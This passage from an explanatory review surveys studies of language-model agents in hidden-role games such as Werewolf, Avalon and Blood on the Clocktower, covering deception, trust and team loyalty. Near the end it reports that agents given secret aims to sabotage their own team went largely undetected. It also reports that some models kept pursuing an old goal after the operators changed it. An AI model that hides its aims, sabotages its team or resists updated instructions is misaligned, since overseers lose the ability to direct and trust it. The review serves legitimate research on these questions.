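In one game, Astra played the evil side against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon, Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good character who learns who might be evil. One of Harper's minions was the Baron, whose power didn't require it to stay alive. The Baron whispered to Harper, "I'm expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper." The Undertaker is a good character who learns the role of an executed player. Harper accused the Baron, and the village executed it. When the Undertaker confirmed that the dead player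 had been the Baron, Harper became the most trusted player at the table, and evil won.

This is better evidence of team play than the Werewolf votes, because the Baron proposed its own execution. Dying is less of a disadvantage in this game than in Werewolf, since dead players can keep talking, but a player concerned only with its own survival would still have no reason to volunteer.

In another game, Opus 5.5 played the evil side against Opus 4.6. The village had correctly identified the Demon, and one minion had the power to take over if the Demon died. The minion joined the accusation on the condition that, if the game continued after the execution, the village would next execute the player claiming to be the Saint. The claim was true, and executing the Saint would make the good team lose immediately. The Saint, convinced that the Demon was about to die, accepted the deal. The Demon used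 its last words to urge the village to keep to it.

The minion's vote could reflect either loyalty or ambition, because the minion would inherit the most important role on the team. The Demon's last words are clearer evidence of cooperation, because the Demon was about to be executed anyway and only its team could benefit from the trap.

### Why the results are hard to compare

Some of the difference between the two experiments is probably real progress, since evil teams can share the three safe roles in every game and the earlier teams did not do so when unprompted. But the experiments had no model in common, and they used different prompts and different programs to run the game, so the comparison does not establish that models learned to cooperate.

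Those programs can affect play considerably. Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* describes another Clocktower tournament that requires models to consider several possible versions of the hidden roles before acting. This requirement significantly improved performance for all kinds of models, including those that already reasoned before answering. The earlier Claude experiment cleared each player's detailed history every night and left only its notes, so an agent could lose a plan it had made with a teammate if its notes omitted it.

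Like the Game Arena ratings, the Elo gap combines games on both sides. Blanco (2026) summarises Patel's results in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* and attributes OpenAI's advantage to games on the good side, where its models were more sceptical of isolated evidence. On the evil side, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were almost level. If this is right, much of Astra's lead reflects skill at resisting deception rather than at planning it.

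The Clocktower Radio leaderboard reports the two sides separately. In each match, two models play two games, swapping teams after the first. The table shows five of the 25 entries as of May 2026, with 95% confidence intervals after the ratings.

| Model | Rating | Wins as good | Wins as evil | Matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1,747 ± 105 | 76% | 74% | 34 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1,743 ± 101 | 88% | 58% | 26 |
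| GPT-5.4 (low reasoning) | 1,678 ± 55 | 78% | 52% | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,636 ± 77 | 68% | 42% | 31 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,227 ± 92 | 13% | 37% | 30 |

Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro have almost the same rating, but Kimi's results are more even across the two sides. With so few matches, the 16-point difference in their evil win rates could easily be due to chance. Across all 1,322 games, the good side won 60%, so an evil win rate of 50% is well above average.

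The leaderboard also shows how much rankings depend on the setup. GPT-5.4 scored 42 points above Opus 4.6 on Clocktower Radio, but the gaps reported by Patel and Blanco imply that it was about 150 points below in Patel's tournament. The reversal is larger than the leaderboard's margins of error can explain. The amount of reasoning, the opponents and the program may all have contributed.

Evil teams on Clocktower Radio had many chances to carry out plans like those in Patel's examples. A minion inherited the Demon's role 114 times through the power used in the Saint game. Another 40 times, the Demon, called the Imp in this version, killed itself at night to pass its role to a minion. Good teams executed the Saint 61 times. But these totals don't show how often evil players planned these outcomes together.

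Patel's examples are similarly limited because the plays were chosen for being impressive. If an elaborate sacrifice occurs in one game out of 50, someone who reads 30 games will more likely than not see none. According to Blanco, the benchmark's website has published 538 games with every player's reasoning, so researchers could count how often evil teams plan a sacrifice and how often it helps them.

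In Patel's tournament, evil teammates were also always copies of the same model. A copy may be unusually quick to understand a plan it would have produced itself. The earlier experiment seems to have used one Claude model per game too, so being copies isn't enough for good teamwork. But it may have helped Astra and Opus 5.5, and neither experiment shows how well they would cooperate with a different model. Researchers could separate these explanations by running the older Claude models in Patel's program, then pairing Astra with an Opus minion and comparing the results with same-model teams.

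### When a proven ally is wrong

A teammate known to be honest can still be wrong. In one of the earlier Claude games, a player called Emily was the Virgin, a good character whose power can prove its holder's allegiance, and the power had already proved that she was good. Another player, Susan, claimed to be the Investigator and accused Emily of being an evil minion. Emily answered that Susan had to be lying because "real Investigators get true info about Virgins", even when poisoned. This was incorrect, because a poisoned Investigator can receive false information about anyone.

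Three other good players accepted the rule and gave it as their reason for voting to execute Susan. The researcher found that none of them had questioned it in their private reasoning. Susan was the Demon, so the good team won despite the mistake. The players may have trusted Emily's account of the rules because they knew she was on their side, although her proven role showed only that she had no motive to deceive them.

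In another game, the models copied bad reasoning from a player whose allegiance nobody had proven, which suggests a broader cause than trust in a known ally. A Demon deliberately misstated the rules to discredit a good player who had caught it. The others rejected the argument, but for the wrong reason. One player gave an irrelevant explanation involving the Spy, and several others repeated it, including the Demon's own minion.

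## Honesty and trust among players who must guess their allies

Werewolves know from the first night whom they can trust, but villagers have to guess, and they usually have to talk to their allies in front of the werewolves. Villagers can't agree on a code in secret because they don't know each other's roles. A werewolf also knows more about the teams than a plain villager does, so it can interpret any hint at least as well. A Seer who hides its role from the werewolves also hides it from the Doctor. The detective in Braverman and colleagues' proof avoids these problems only because the proof assumes secure private messages.

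In a public discussion, a villager can't tell the truth to allies and lie to enemies in the same sentence, even if it is sure who they are. It can treat the two groups differently only through its votes and night actions, such as the Doctor's choice of whom to protect.

### Whether the Seer should speak

In the earlier example, player 3 is the Seer and knows that player 2 is a werewolf. Six players are alive, two of them werewolves. If player 3 says nothing and the village votes at random, it votes out a werewolf with probability 1/3. If player 3 accuses player 2 and the vote becomes a choice between the two of them, the village votes out a werewolf whenever it believes player 3. For that day's vote, speaking is better if the village believes the Seer more than a third of the time.

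A Seer who speaks up becomes the werewolves' obvious target the following night, while one who stays silent is only one of three or four possible victims. But if the Seer speaks, the Doctor knows whom to protect. Waiting is also risky, because the first vote in such a small village nearly decides the game.

A Seer that withholds what it knows can also look guilty. In *WOLF*, average suspicion of the Seer was 57.2% before it revealed its knowledge and 48.5% afterwards. Seers labelled 45 of their own 61 statements deceptive, about the same proportion as the werewolves (56 of 74), and listeners flagged the two roles about equally often. The benchmark's counts are small and its tables inconsistent, but *WOLF* plausibly suggests that a Seer who delays and hedges sounds as if it is hiding something.

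Speaking up helps only if the village can tell the Seer from an impostor. A five-player game in *Enhancing Consistency of Werewolf AI through Dialogue Summarization and Persona Information* (2026) includes the possessed, a human who wins with the werewolf. The real Seer, player 5, truthfully announced that it had checked player 1 and found a human. But player 1 was the possessed, so the Seer had vouched for an enemy. Player 1 then claimed to be the real Seer and said it had checked player 5 and found the werewolf. A specific claim like this at least gives other players something to question. Asked why it had chosen to check player 5, player 1 cited player 5's quick counterclaim, which had not yet happened on the night of the supposed check.

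False claims from the villagers' own side make the real Seer harder to recognise. In *Team 14 submission for Werewolf AGI-thon*, a contestant describes a bot that at first always claimed to be the Seer and accused a random player each day, in order to get voted out less often than other bots. The contestant also treated other players' Seer claims as noise because either of two werewolves could make one, but rival claims still narrow the list of suspects.

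### What silence costs the village

*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested six models as the villagers' side, always against werewolves played by GPT-4o. The villagers include a Seer, a Witch and a Guard, and the players elect a sheriff whose vote counts one and a half times. Each game continued from the end of a first night that GPT-4o agents had played.

In one game, with GPT-4o on both sides, the Seer learned on the first night that Lucy was a werewolf. It told nobody and decided not to run for sheriff, to avoid attracting the werewolves' attention. When the werewolves attacked the Seer, the Witch didn't use the antidote because it thought it knew too little. The Seer died, and the village lost the game.

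Zhu and colleagues blame a lack of trust between teammates. That fits the Seer's failure to count on the Witch and the Guard, whose job includes protecting players like it, but the Seer said it was worried about its enemies. The Witch also hesitated partly because the Seer had stayed silent, so the Witch had not been told that the victim was the village's most valuable player.

Openness worked much better in a game won by Llama 3.3 70B. The Guard died on the first night, and the Witch revealed its role and won the election for sheriff. On the second day, the Seer announced its role and both of its results, one of which cleared the Witch. When the werewolves killed the Witch, the sheriff's badge passed to the Seer, who exposed another werewolf. The Seer died next and passed the badge to the last villager, who outvoted the last werewolf by 1.5 votes to 1. Under the rules of most versions described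 earlier, however, the werewolves would already have won with one player left on each side.

| Villagers' model | Villagers' win rate | Cooperation score (out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.1% | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o | 24.7% | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% | 75.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.2% | 60.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.1% | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1% | 60.0 |

Judging from the percentages, each model played roughly 90 games. The gap between Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o is about one and a half standard errors, so it doesn't establish that Llama 3.3 was the better villager. Both clearly did better than the other models.

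Good communication wasn't enough to win. GPT-4o graded each team's communication and planning from the game logs and scored GPT-3.5 almost as high as Llama 3.3, which won nearly four times as often. The benchmark's separate points system gives the villagers a point for each extra day the Seer survives, even if the Seer has told them nothing.

Revealing a role without evidence doesn't help. A Seer played by Llama 3.1 8B kept declaring its role and its innocence and promised to share future findings, but reported no result. The villagers had little reason to believe it and voted it out on the first day, though its claim was true.

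### Telling allies things that aren't true

Players on the good side also mislead their allies with false statements. In the complete GPT-3.5 game printed by Yuzhuang Xu and colleagues, the Seer, player 4, learned on the first night that player 2 was a werewolf, but told everyone the next morning that it had no clear suspicions. The Seer named player 2 as a werewolf on the second and third days, but abstained from the third day's vote. On the fourth day it claimed to be a villager with no clear suspicions, then voted to eliminate player 2. The village voted out player 2 on the fifth day and won, helped by a Witch who had poisoned the other werewolf early on and by player 2, who passed up a kill on the fourth night.

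The denial on the fourth day is hard to justify as strategy. Several players, including the werewolf, had already worked out that player 4 was probably the Seer, so the lie could hardly hide anything from the enemy. It also undermined an accusation that the village needed to believe. GPT-3.5 may simply have lost track of what it had said.

Another Seer in the same study told a more useful lie. It had verified that player 1 was a werewolf, but told the village that it suspected player 1 because player 1 had been talkative. Xu and colleagues point out that the Seer can't hear other players at night, so it invented the observation. They interpret the lie as a way to warn teammates without revealing the Seer's role.

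The Seer's false reason helps hide its role, but it also misleads its allies about how much to trust its true conclusion. A verified result is close to proof, while talkativeness is weak evidence, so a sensible villager would give the warning far less weight than it deserved, and the Seer's allies would lose most of the value of what it knows. A villager who believed the reason might also start suspecting other talkative players.

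Players can also use such lies to find enemies. In One Night Ultimate Werewolf, some roles can swap other players' cards, and *hidden role games as a trusted model eval* describes how a good player could exploit this. For example, Alice falsely claims to have swapped Bob's and Charlie's cards. If Bob was the werewolf, he may think he is now a villager and admit his original role. But Charlie, a villager, may also believe the lie, think he has become the werewolf, and start deceiving his real allies.

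Some of this secrecy comes from the researchers' prompts. Xu and colleagues' published rules include a tip not to reveal one's role casually, although the researchers say they left out tips about strategic behaviour when studying that behaviour. The prompts in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) go further by requiring the Seer and the Witch to choose a "disguise role" before speaking. If a Seer hides its role under such instructions, that is only weak evidence of what the model would do without them.

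### How Merlin can help without being identified

Merlin faces a harder version of the Seer's problem. A Seer can reveal everything and hope the Doctor protects it, but Merlin has to stay hidden from the Assassin until the game ends. Wang and colleagues prompt their Assassin to review how each player contributed to past missions, so the good advice Merlin gave earlier becomes evidence of its role.

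The evil players can also interpret that advice better, because they know the teams and recognise an accurate accusation at once. An ordinary good player can't tell whether the accusation is informed, a lucky guess or a lie.

Suppose that in a five-player game Merlin always names the true evil pair, while everyone else names a random pair of other players, out of six possible pairs. Player X names a pair, and it happens to be correct. The Assassin started with three candidates for Merlin, so the probability that X is Merlin becomes

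(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/6) = 3/4.

An ordinary good player who hears the same words must also consider that X may be evil. For this player, a similar calculation puts the probability that X's accusation is right at 47%, up from 17%.

Now suppose Merlin names the true pair only half the time and otherwise guesses like everyone else. When X names the right pair, the ally's probability that the pair is right rises to only 33%, while the Assassin is still 64% sure that X is Merlin. In this example, the ally loses 44% of what it would have learned from the accusation if Merlin had not been vague, and the Assassin loses only 27%.

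Merlin is safer repeating conclusions that other players could also have reached. If mission results let ordinary good players identify both evil players half the time, even a Merlin who is always right leaves the Assassin only 50% sure who Merlin is. Merlin can therefore wait for public evidence and argue from it. Ordinary good players can help by hiding how little they know, because a player who openly suspects the wrong person is clearly not Merlin. *InMind* (2025), a benchmark that uses six-player Avalon, includes in its role description a rule that ordinary good players must avoid revealing too much of their suspicion, to protect Merlin's cover.

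### Trust as a game goes on

Xu and colleagues tried to track how trust changes during a game. For each stage, they drew a table with a row and a column for each of the seven players, and marked a cell when one player's words showed that it considered another a teammate. Acting on another player's accusation counted, as did revealing dangerous information in the belief that teammates would help, but merely agreeing with someone didn't.

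Xu and colleagues tabulate trust between players in two games, each lasting five days. In both, trust gradually increased, though players sometimes withdrew it after reconsidering. In the game where agents could draw on experience from 20 earlier games, players seemed more willing to trust one another, and especially to form mutual trust. Xu and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why experience improved the villagers' win rate.

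Two games are too few to establish a trend. Trust should also rise in any game where players keep learning about one another, and the tables don't separate well-placed trust from trust in a werewolf. The next section covers whether players carry trust over from one game to the next.

The researchers also tested whether GPT-3.5 was just repeating what it had learned from Werewolf games in its training data. They replaced the role names with unrelated ones, such as "pretty girl" for "werewolf", or with names of opposite meaning, and similar behaviour still appeared. The names alone are therefore unlikely to explain the behaviour. But a game in which a secret team kills somebody every night is recognisable under any name, and the study gives no counts for the renamed games.

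### Choosing teammates without a shared plan

*Cooperation on the Fly* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2023) uses Avalon to study ad hoc teamwork, in which agents cooperate with teammates without prior arrangement. Its benchmark, AvalonPlay, has four good players and three evil ones, and the evil players must sabotage every mission they join. One sabotage is enough to fail any of the first three missions, but each of the last two fails only if there are at least two sabotages. Merlin is prompted to be discreet, but the scoring doesn't reward discretion because the results don't count the Assassin's guess at Merlin's identity.

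The researchers found that GPT-4 agents often forgot early events and relied on the latest round. Their agent, CodeAct, addresses this when a good player has to choose a team as leader. It retrieves the player's private knowledge and the public record of missions, and GPT-4 writes a short Python program to work out who is probably good. The agent runs the program, corrects it if it fails, and uses the output to choose the team. The other methods in the table reason in ordinary language, including ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting.

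| GPT-4 agent | Good side won game | Missions succeeded | Good leader chose a successful team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, without discussion | 46.6% | 48.0% | 69.3% |
| Basic, with discussion | 50.0% | 51.3% | 64.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 53.3% | 54.7% | 70.7% |
| ReAct | 50.0% | 52.6% | 63.4% |
| CodeAct | 63.3% | 59.3% | 83.0% |

With 30 games per setting, CodeAct won only four more games than the basic agent, which could easily be chance. Its advantage in choosing teams is more convincing. Discussion made little difference, perhaps because the missions already revealed so much. Evil players had to sabotage, so if any of the first three missions succeeded, everyone on it was good. In a version where evil players can choose not to sabotage, leaders would have to rely more on what others say.

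Discussion can also spread errors among allies. In one game, player 2 correctly recalled that player 6 had been on the previous successful mission. Player 5 then said that player 6 hadn't been on a mission recently. If player 5 was good, this was an honest mistake, but it could mislead a teammate as much as a lie would.

CodeAct made an error in Shi and colleagues' worked example. The missions had proved that players 2, 4 and 7 were good, that player 1 was evil, and that at most one of players 3 and 5 was evil. Since there are three evil players, player 6 had to be evil, but the program stopped after finding two and marked player 6 as good. The agent then chose players 2, 3, 4 and 6, leaving out player 7, whom it had proved good. One evil player can't make a late mission fail, so the measure would still count this team as successful.

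GPT-4 played every seat in these comparisons, so although the agents had no shared plan, they were all copies of the same model. The results don't show how well GPT-4 would judge or cooperate with a different model.

### When the majority votes out its own

*The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) tested a similar game without a Seer or other special roles. Three traitors know one another and meet privately at night, while seven "faithful" players have only the public discussion, the votes and the roles of eliminated players to go on. Each model played ten games, filling all ten seats in each.

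| Model | Faithful players' votes that hit a traitor | Faithful players who agreed on a target | Traitors surviving | Faithful players surviving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56% | 83% | 33% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 73% | 33% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 58% | 93% | 40% |

GPT-4o's faithful players did far worse than chance. On the first day, three of the eight players a faithful player can vote for are traitors, so a random vote would pick a traitor 37.5% of the time. The averages and their spread imply that the traitors won all ten GPT-4o games and in eight of them the group never voted out a traitor. With the other two models, the faithful players won four or five games out of ten.

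More faithful players survived with GPT-4o only because the traitors won so quickly. If every vote removes a faithful player, the teams are the same size after two days, with three of the seven faithful players still alive. When the faithful players hold out longer, fewer of them survive.

In one GPT-4o game, the traitors (players 0, 1 and 8) turned the group against an innocent ally. They killed player 6, who had become more active in the discussion, and agreed to direct suspicion at player 7. The next day, player 0 called player 7's constant agreement suspicious. Players 2 and 3 took up the idea, and the group turned on player 7. Player 3 had also questioned player 8's silence, and player 9 wanted to look at both players 7 and 8, but the group didn't follow up on player 8.

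Curvo concludes that the ability to deceive may grow faster than the ability to detect deception. That is possible, but the experiment can't measure the two abilities separately because GPT-4o played both teams. Its traitors may have been unusually persuasive, its faithful players unusually easy to persuade, or both. Having GPT-4o traitors play against DeepSeek-V3 faithful players, and the reverse, would help distinguish these explanations.

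Two of the study's other measures are misleading. "Trust network stability" is the share of players who vote for the same target two rounds in a row. But when a group agrees on a target, that player leaves the game, and those who voted for them must choose someone else. DeepSeek-V3 had the most agreement among faithful players and the lowest stability (0.03), but this doesn't mean its players trusted one another less. The "deception effectiveness score" is meant to be the share of rounds in which the group removes a faithful player and every traitor voted for that player. Every model scores 1.00, which can't be right because the group voted out two thirds of the traitors in the DeepSeek-V3 games.

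### Too much trust and too little

When players have to vote somebody out, trusting an enemy and distrusting an ally can be the same mistake. The GPT-4o players who adopted player 0's suspicion believed a traitor too readily and so condemned player 7 too readily. A general instruction to be more trusting or more sceptical wouldn't fix this, because they needed to tell the two players apart.

Other decisions show the two failures separately. Excessive caution is clearest when an agent has something useful and doesn't use it, as with the GPT-4o Seer and Witch in *MultiAgentBench*. GPT-3.5 villagers show a milder form in the game Xu and colleagues printed. On the first day, everyone except one werewolf abstained. After the Seer named player 2, the village took three more days to vote that player out.

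Agents trust too much when they accept a claim without checking it, as the Claude players did with the false rule about the Virgin in Blood on the Clocktower. The GPT-4 players in AvalonPlay came close to this when all seven publicly supported the same team for the fifth mission. Three of the seven were evil, so some of the support had to come from players who wanted the mission to fail. Player 2 cited the team's previous success, but that showed only that the team contained at most one evil player.

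GPT-4o showed both failures, so neither is a fixed trait of the model. In *MultiAgentBench*, its Seer had a secret to protect and was too cautious about revealing it. In *The Traitors*, its faithful players had no secrets and no verified information, and they followed the most confident story. Newer models are not necessarily as cautious in the Seer role. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's Seers were outspoken in the *Game Arena* tests.

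It is unclear whether Seers stay silent because they distrust their allies or only because other players would hear. Researchers could test this by letting a Seer send a private message to a player it has already checked and cleared. If the Seer shares its results privately but not in public, the problem is the public channel. If it still withholds them, it is too cautious even with a proven ally.

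## What agents do when their team or their aim changes

In most of the games described so far, an agent keeps the same team and aim throughout. A werewolf that defends its partner might be loyal to that player, loyal to any werewolf, or only trying to win. Researchers can separate these possibilities by changing an agent's team or aim. They have dealt new roles to the same players, swapped roles during a game, given one player a private aim, and added a player who belongs to neither side.

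### The same players with new roles

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Suveen Ellawela had GPT-5.1 agents play 188 games of Avalon. In the longest series, five agents called Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana and Eve played 50 games in a row, with roles dealt at random each time. After each game, the program revealed everyone's role, and each agent wrote notes on its own play and on every other player. It could read these notes in later games.

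Roles are dealt at random, so Bob's team in one game doesn't predict his team in the next. It could still help to know how Bob behaves in each role, and the agents did distinguish between roles in their notes. They called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good, and never after games in which he was evil. The counts were 28 and 1 for Alice, and 16 and 1 for Eve. Players are good in three games out of five, which explains only a small part of the difference.

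However, the agents wrote these notes after learning the roles. An agent that has just learned Bob was evil is unlikely to call him straightforward, even if he sounded the same as usual. The notes therefore don't show that any agent could recognise the difference during play.

The agents also let reputations from earlier games influence them, even though roles were dealt at random. Ellawela counted the favourable words in the notes from the first 20 games. Alice and Diana had received the most, and Bob and Eve the fewest. Over the next 30 games, Alice and Diana filled 150 places on approved missions, 46% more than the 103 that Bob and Eve filled. Excluding the places that leaders gave themselves, the difference was still 38%. Some agents saw the problem, including Bob, who warned in game 35 that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player was now evil.

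This comparison involves only two players against two. A player who happened to be on the good side more often in the early games would collect more praise, and one who was on the good side more often in the later games would probably join more missions. Leaders may also have favoured some names for unrelated reasons. Ellawela also ran games without memory, which could show whether Alice and Diana were popular there too. The evil side won 40 of 60 games with memory and 48 of 60 without, so memory may have helped the good side, but the gap could be due to chance.

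Another part of the study varied how much the agents reasoned before acting. An evil player can let early missions succeed to gain trust. Evil players did this in none of six games at low reasoning effort, five of six at medium and four of six at high. Ellawela compares the combined 75% at the two higher levels with 36% in a larger set of 76 low-effort games.

Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap, even in samples this small. But the agents kept their memories in these games too, so if patience worked for one evil player, the others could read about it and copy it. Because the few games at each level were linked in this way, they are weaker evidence than the same number of separate games.

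Ellawela doesn't report whether agents treated former partners differently, which would be the most direct test of personal loyalty, but the saved games could be used to check. For example, if Bob and Eve were evil together in one game and Bob is good in the next, Bob might be slower than other players to suspect Eve.

### When a player may not know its own team

In One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a player's team can change during the game. *Learning to Discuss Strategically* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with five players and eight cards: two Werewolves, two Villagers, a Seer, a Robber, a Troublemaker and an Insomniac. Three cards stay undealt. During the only night, the Robber may swap cards with another player and look at the new card. The Troublemaker then swaps two other players' cards without looking, and the Insomniac checks its own card last. After three rounds of discussion,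 the players vote once. Each player's final card decides their team, and the village wins if it votes out at least one werewolf.

Some players therefore don't know which team they end up on. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025) describes another version with a Drunk, who must swap its card for an undealt one without looking at the new card.

In a game printed by Jin and colleagues, two players each acted for the team they believed they were on. Player 1, the Robber, took player 4's Werewolf card. Player 1 knew this and falsely claimed to be the Seer. Player 4 was now on the village's side but didn't know it, so it lied as a werewolf would, claiming to be the Troublemaker and then the Seer, and accusing an innocent player. Player 1 later admitted to the swap, and the vote removed both player 1 and a villager. Player 4 won with the village, which it had misled throughout the discussion.

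The possibility of a swap can break up an alliance. Jin and colleagues analyse a three-player game in which two players start as werewolves and the third is the Robber. The werewolves recognise each other before the Robber acts. If nobody may speak, the game has an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone) where the Robber takes one of the werewolves' cards at random and the two original werewolves vote for each other.

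Player 1 can work out that it gains nothing by protecting its original partner. If the Robber took player 2's card, player 2 is now an enemy and the Robber is an ally, so player 1 should vote for player 2. If the Robber took player 1's card, both other players will vote for player 1, who loses whatever it does.

If the Robber can speak, its prospects depend on α, the probability that the werewolves assign to its not having swapped at all. In the equilibria that Jin and colleagues derive, with a win counting as 1 and a loss as −1, the Robber's expected result is

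1 + 1/(2α) − 1/(4α²), for α between 1/4 and 1/2.

This rises from −1 at α = 1/4 to 0.25 at α = 1/3 and 1 at α = 1/2. The Robber does best if it leaves the others thinking that a swap and no swap are equally likely, whether or not it swapped.

Jin and colleagues also recorded whether GPT-4 chose an honest or a deceptive tactic for each of 1,800 speeches in 120 five-player games. Players who started as werewolves chose deception about 75% of the time, Robbers 23%, Insomniacs 11%, and the other roles about 2%. The researchers think Robbers and Insomniacs chose deception more often than the other non-werewolf roles because only those two can discover that they have become werewolves.

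A rough calculation supports them. A Robber who takes a random player's card gets a Werewolf card with probability 2/7. If these Robbers deceive as often as original werewolves (75%) and the rest as rarely as villagers (2%), the overall rate for Robbers should be 2/7 × 75% + 5/7 × 2%, or about 23%. The same calculation gives about 9% for the Insomniac. The published figures are sorted only by starting role, but they are close to what we would expect if GPT-4 changed sides whenever it saw a new card.

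An agent that changes sides may still play badly for its new team. One agent reasoned correctly that it had gone from Robber to werewolf, then truthfully told everyone whose card it had taken. Jin and colleagues' own agent adds a small trained network that picks a tactic before each speech. The tactics are offering evidence, accusing someone and defending someone, each done honestly or deceptively. The network learned from the GPT-4 games which choices led to victory for the player's final team. In the same position as the first agent, this one claimed to be the Seer and vouched for another player.

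An agent using the trained network won 70% of games when the other players ran on Google's Gemini and 50% when they ran on GPT-4. An agent that let the language model pick the tactic won 62% and 37%, and one with ordinary prompting won 40% and 30%. Each figure comes from 30 games, so the trained network's advantage over the model's own choice of tactic could be chance.

### One player with a private aim

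In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues kept the roles fixed and changed one player's aim. They used eight-player Werewolf with a Seer, a Doctor, four plain villagers and two werewolves. The player's aim was only to stay alive in some games, and secretly for its own team to lose in others. They tested four models and ran 30 games for each combination of model, role and aim.

With ordinary aims, the village won about 71% of games. When one member of the village aimed only to survive, the win rate fell by 13.75 percentage points on average. The largest fall was 37 points, when Qwen 3.5 played the Doctor. Of the 12 village-side comparisons, only that one was statistically significant. The average is more convincing than the individual comparisons because it covers all 360 games in which a villager aimed only to survive.

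Selfish Doctors did the most damage, because they often used their protection on themselves. The table shows how often they did so.

| Doctor's aim | Qwen 3.5 | Gemma 4 | GPT-5 mini | Llama 3.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help the village | 5.7% | 15.3% | 9.1% | 13.6% |
| Stay alive | 38.0% | 70.3% | 23.7% | 33.3% |
| Make the village lose | 17.1% | 59.7% | 16.2% | 21.0% |

A Doctor that wants the village to lose can protect itself to avoid saving anyone important, so self-protection alone doesn't show that a Doctor's aim is selfish. One such Doctor planned to tell the others truthfully that it would protect itself, as an excuse for refusing to protect the Seer.

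Saboteurs significantly reduced the village's win rate in every village role and with every model. A hostile Seer did the most damage, lowering it by up to 57 points. A selfish Seer might only keep quiet about a werewolf it had found, but a hostile one could invent results. One hostile Seer planned to gain trust by claiming it had checked a dead villager and found them innocent, and then to turn the village against the Doctor.

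Self-preservation had a different effect on werewolves, because even a selfish werewolf needs its team to win. In the reasoning that Fauchard and colleagues examined, werewolves with the ordinary aim usually defended a partner under suspicion, while selfish ones never did. Deserting a partner didn't necessarily hurt the team. With one selfish werewolf, the village won 33% of games with Qwen and 40% with Gemma, significantly less than usual. The village's win rate didn't change significantly with the other two models.

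Comparing the werewolves also helps answer the earlier question of whether ordinary werewolves sacrifice partners for the team or for themselves. Telling werewolves to care only about their own survival changed how they reasoned about their partners, which suggests that this isn't their only concern by default. However, the researchers read only a small selection of the reasoning texts closely.

To compare reasoning and speech on a larger scale, Fauchard and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and had a program sort similar texts into three groups. The groups largely matched the agents' three aims for private reasoning, but the aims overlapped heavily in public statements. Part of the split in reasoning may be trivial, because agents often restated their instructions in sentences such as "My sole objective is survival". Removing those sentences before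 sorting would show how much of the difference comes from strategy.

Public speech also changed more than the overlap suggests. Seers revealed their role in 36% of their statements when their goal was a village win, but in 20% when their goal was to survive. A Seer who leaves out a result can sound like any other cautious player, so a measure of overall similarity can miss the most important change.

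Twice a day, the researchers asked the other players whether anyone was pursuing an aim that didn't fit their role, and more than 90% of the time they answered that nobody was. They had little evidence, since votes were secret and the game never revealed dead players' roles. The misaligned players did vote differently, especially the saboteurs, so open votes might have exposed some of them.

### A player on neither side

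In Avni Mittal's *Triadic Werewolf*, the Jester wins only by getting voted out, in which case the villagers and the werewolves both lose. Both teams therefore have a reason to avoid voting out the Jester. The ten players are six villagers, a Doctor, two werewolves and the Jester, with no Seer.

Over 60 games with three models, the Jester won 55%, the villagers 37% and the werewolves 8%. Werewolves played by GPT-4.1 voted for the Jester on the first day in 60–70% of games, contributing to their own defeat. The rates were 20–30% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 30–40% for Llama 3.3. Each model played only 20 games, half of them with a Jester that had notes on earlier games. In a larger run with GPT-4.1, in which the program reshuffled the roles every game, the werewolves made this mistake even more often.

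The werewolves' prompt includes a warning not to vote for someone who acts "too suspicious", because that player might be the Jester. To follow it, they have to work out who the Jester is. Mittal had another model read the public transcripts and guess the roles, and it named the Jester correctly only 25% of the time, no better than chance among four roles. A werewolf has more information than this judge because it knows who its partner is, so it can infer that another player who looks like a werewolf may well be the Jester.

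The same prompt also tells werewolves to protect their teammates and "NEVER vote to exile a teammate unless absolutely necessary to maintain cover", so standing by each other is weak evidence of loyalty. On the first day, both werewolves voted for the same player in 60–80% of games, so in those games neither voted against its partner. They may have been following the instruction or joining the village's majority.

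When Mittal replaced the Jester with another villager and had GPT-4.1 play 11 games, the villagers won all of them, so the Jester isn't the main cause of the werewolves' low win rate. Adding the Jester lowered the win rate of the villagers, who had been voting for whoever looked most suspicious.

Doctors in this experiment protected themselves at some point in 80–100% of games, although their aim was the ordinary one of helping the village. Their prompt includes a note that they can save themselves if they feel targeted. Small pieces of advice like this can make agents look selfish or, when the advice is about teammates, loyal.

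### Following an aim or following orders

These results may show that agents are loyal to whatever objective they currently have and help the players who share it, or that they follow instructions in the prompt about particular players. The two explanations are hard to separate because the prompt usually contains both the objective and the instructions.

The evidence partly supports the first reading. The Robber's prompt in One Night Ultimate Werewolf encourages concealment and deception whatever card the Robber ends up with, yet the calculation above suggests that Robbers lied mainly after becoming werewolves. Fauchard and colleagues' saboteurs, given the aim of making their team lose, also developed detailed plans, such as building trust before spreading a false result. Literal obedience to advice about particular players wouldn't produce this behaviour. But an agent that pursues a stated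 aim intelligently is still following an instruction, so none of this shows an attachment that would outlast the prompt.

An agent may also stay loyal to its old team after a change simply because it is continuing a pattern in its own record. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had models manage a simulated stock portfolio for profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the original prompt to make reducing emissions the goal. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, though the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, *Technical Report* (2025), most agents also had trouble returning to their main goal after spending time on another.

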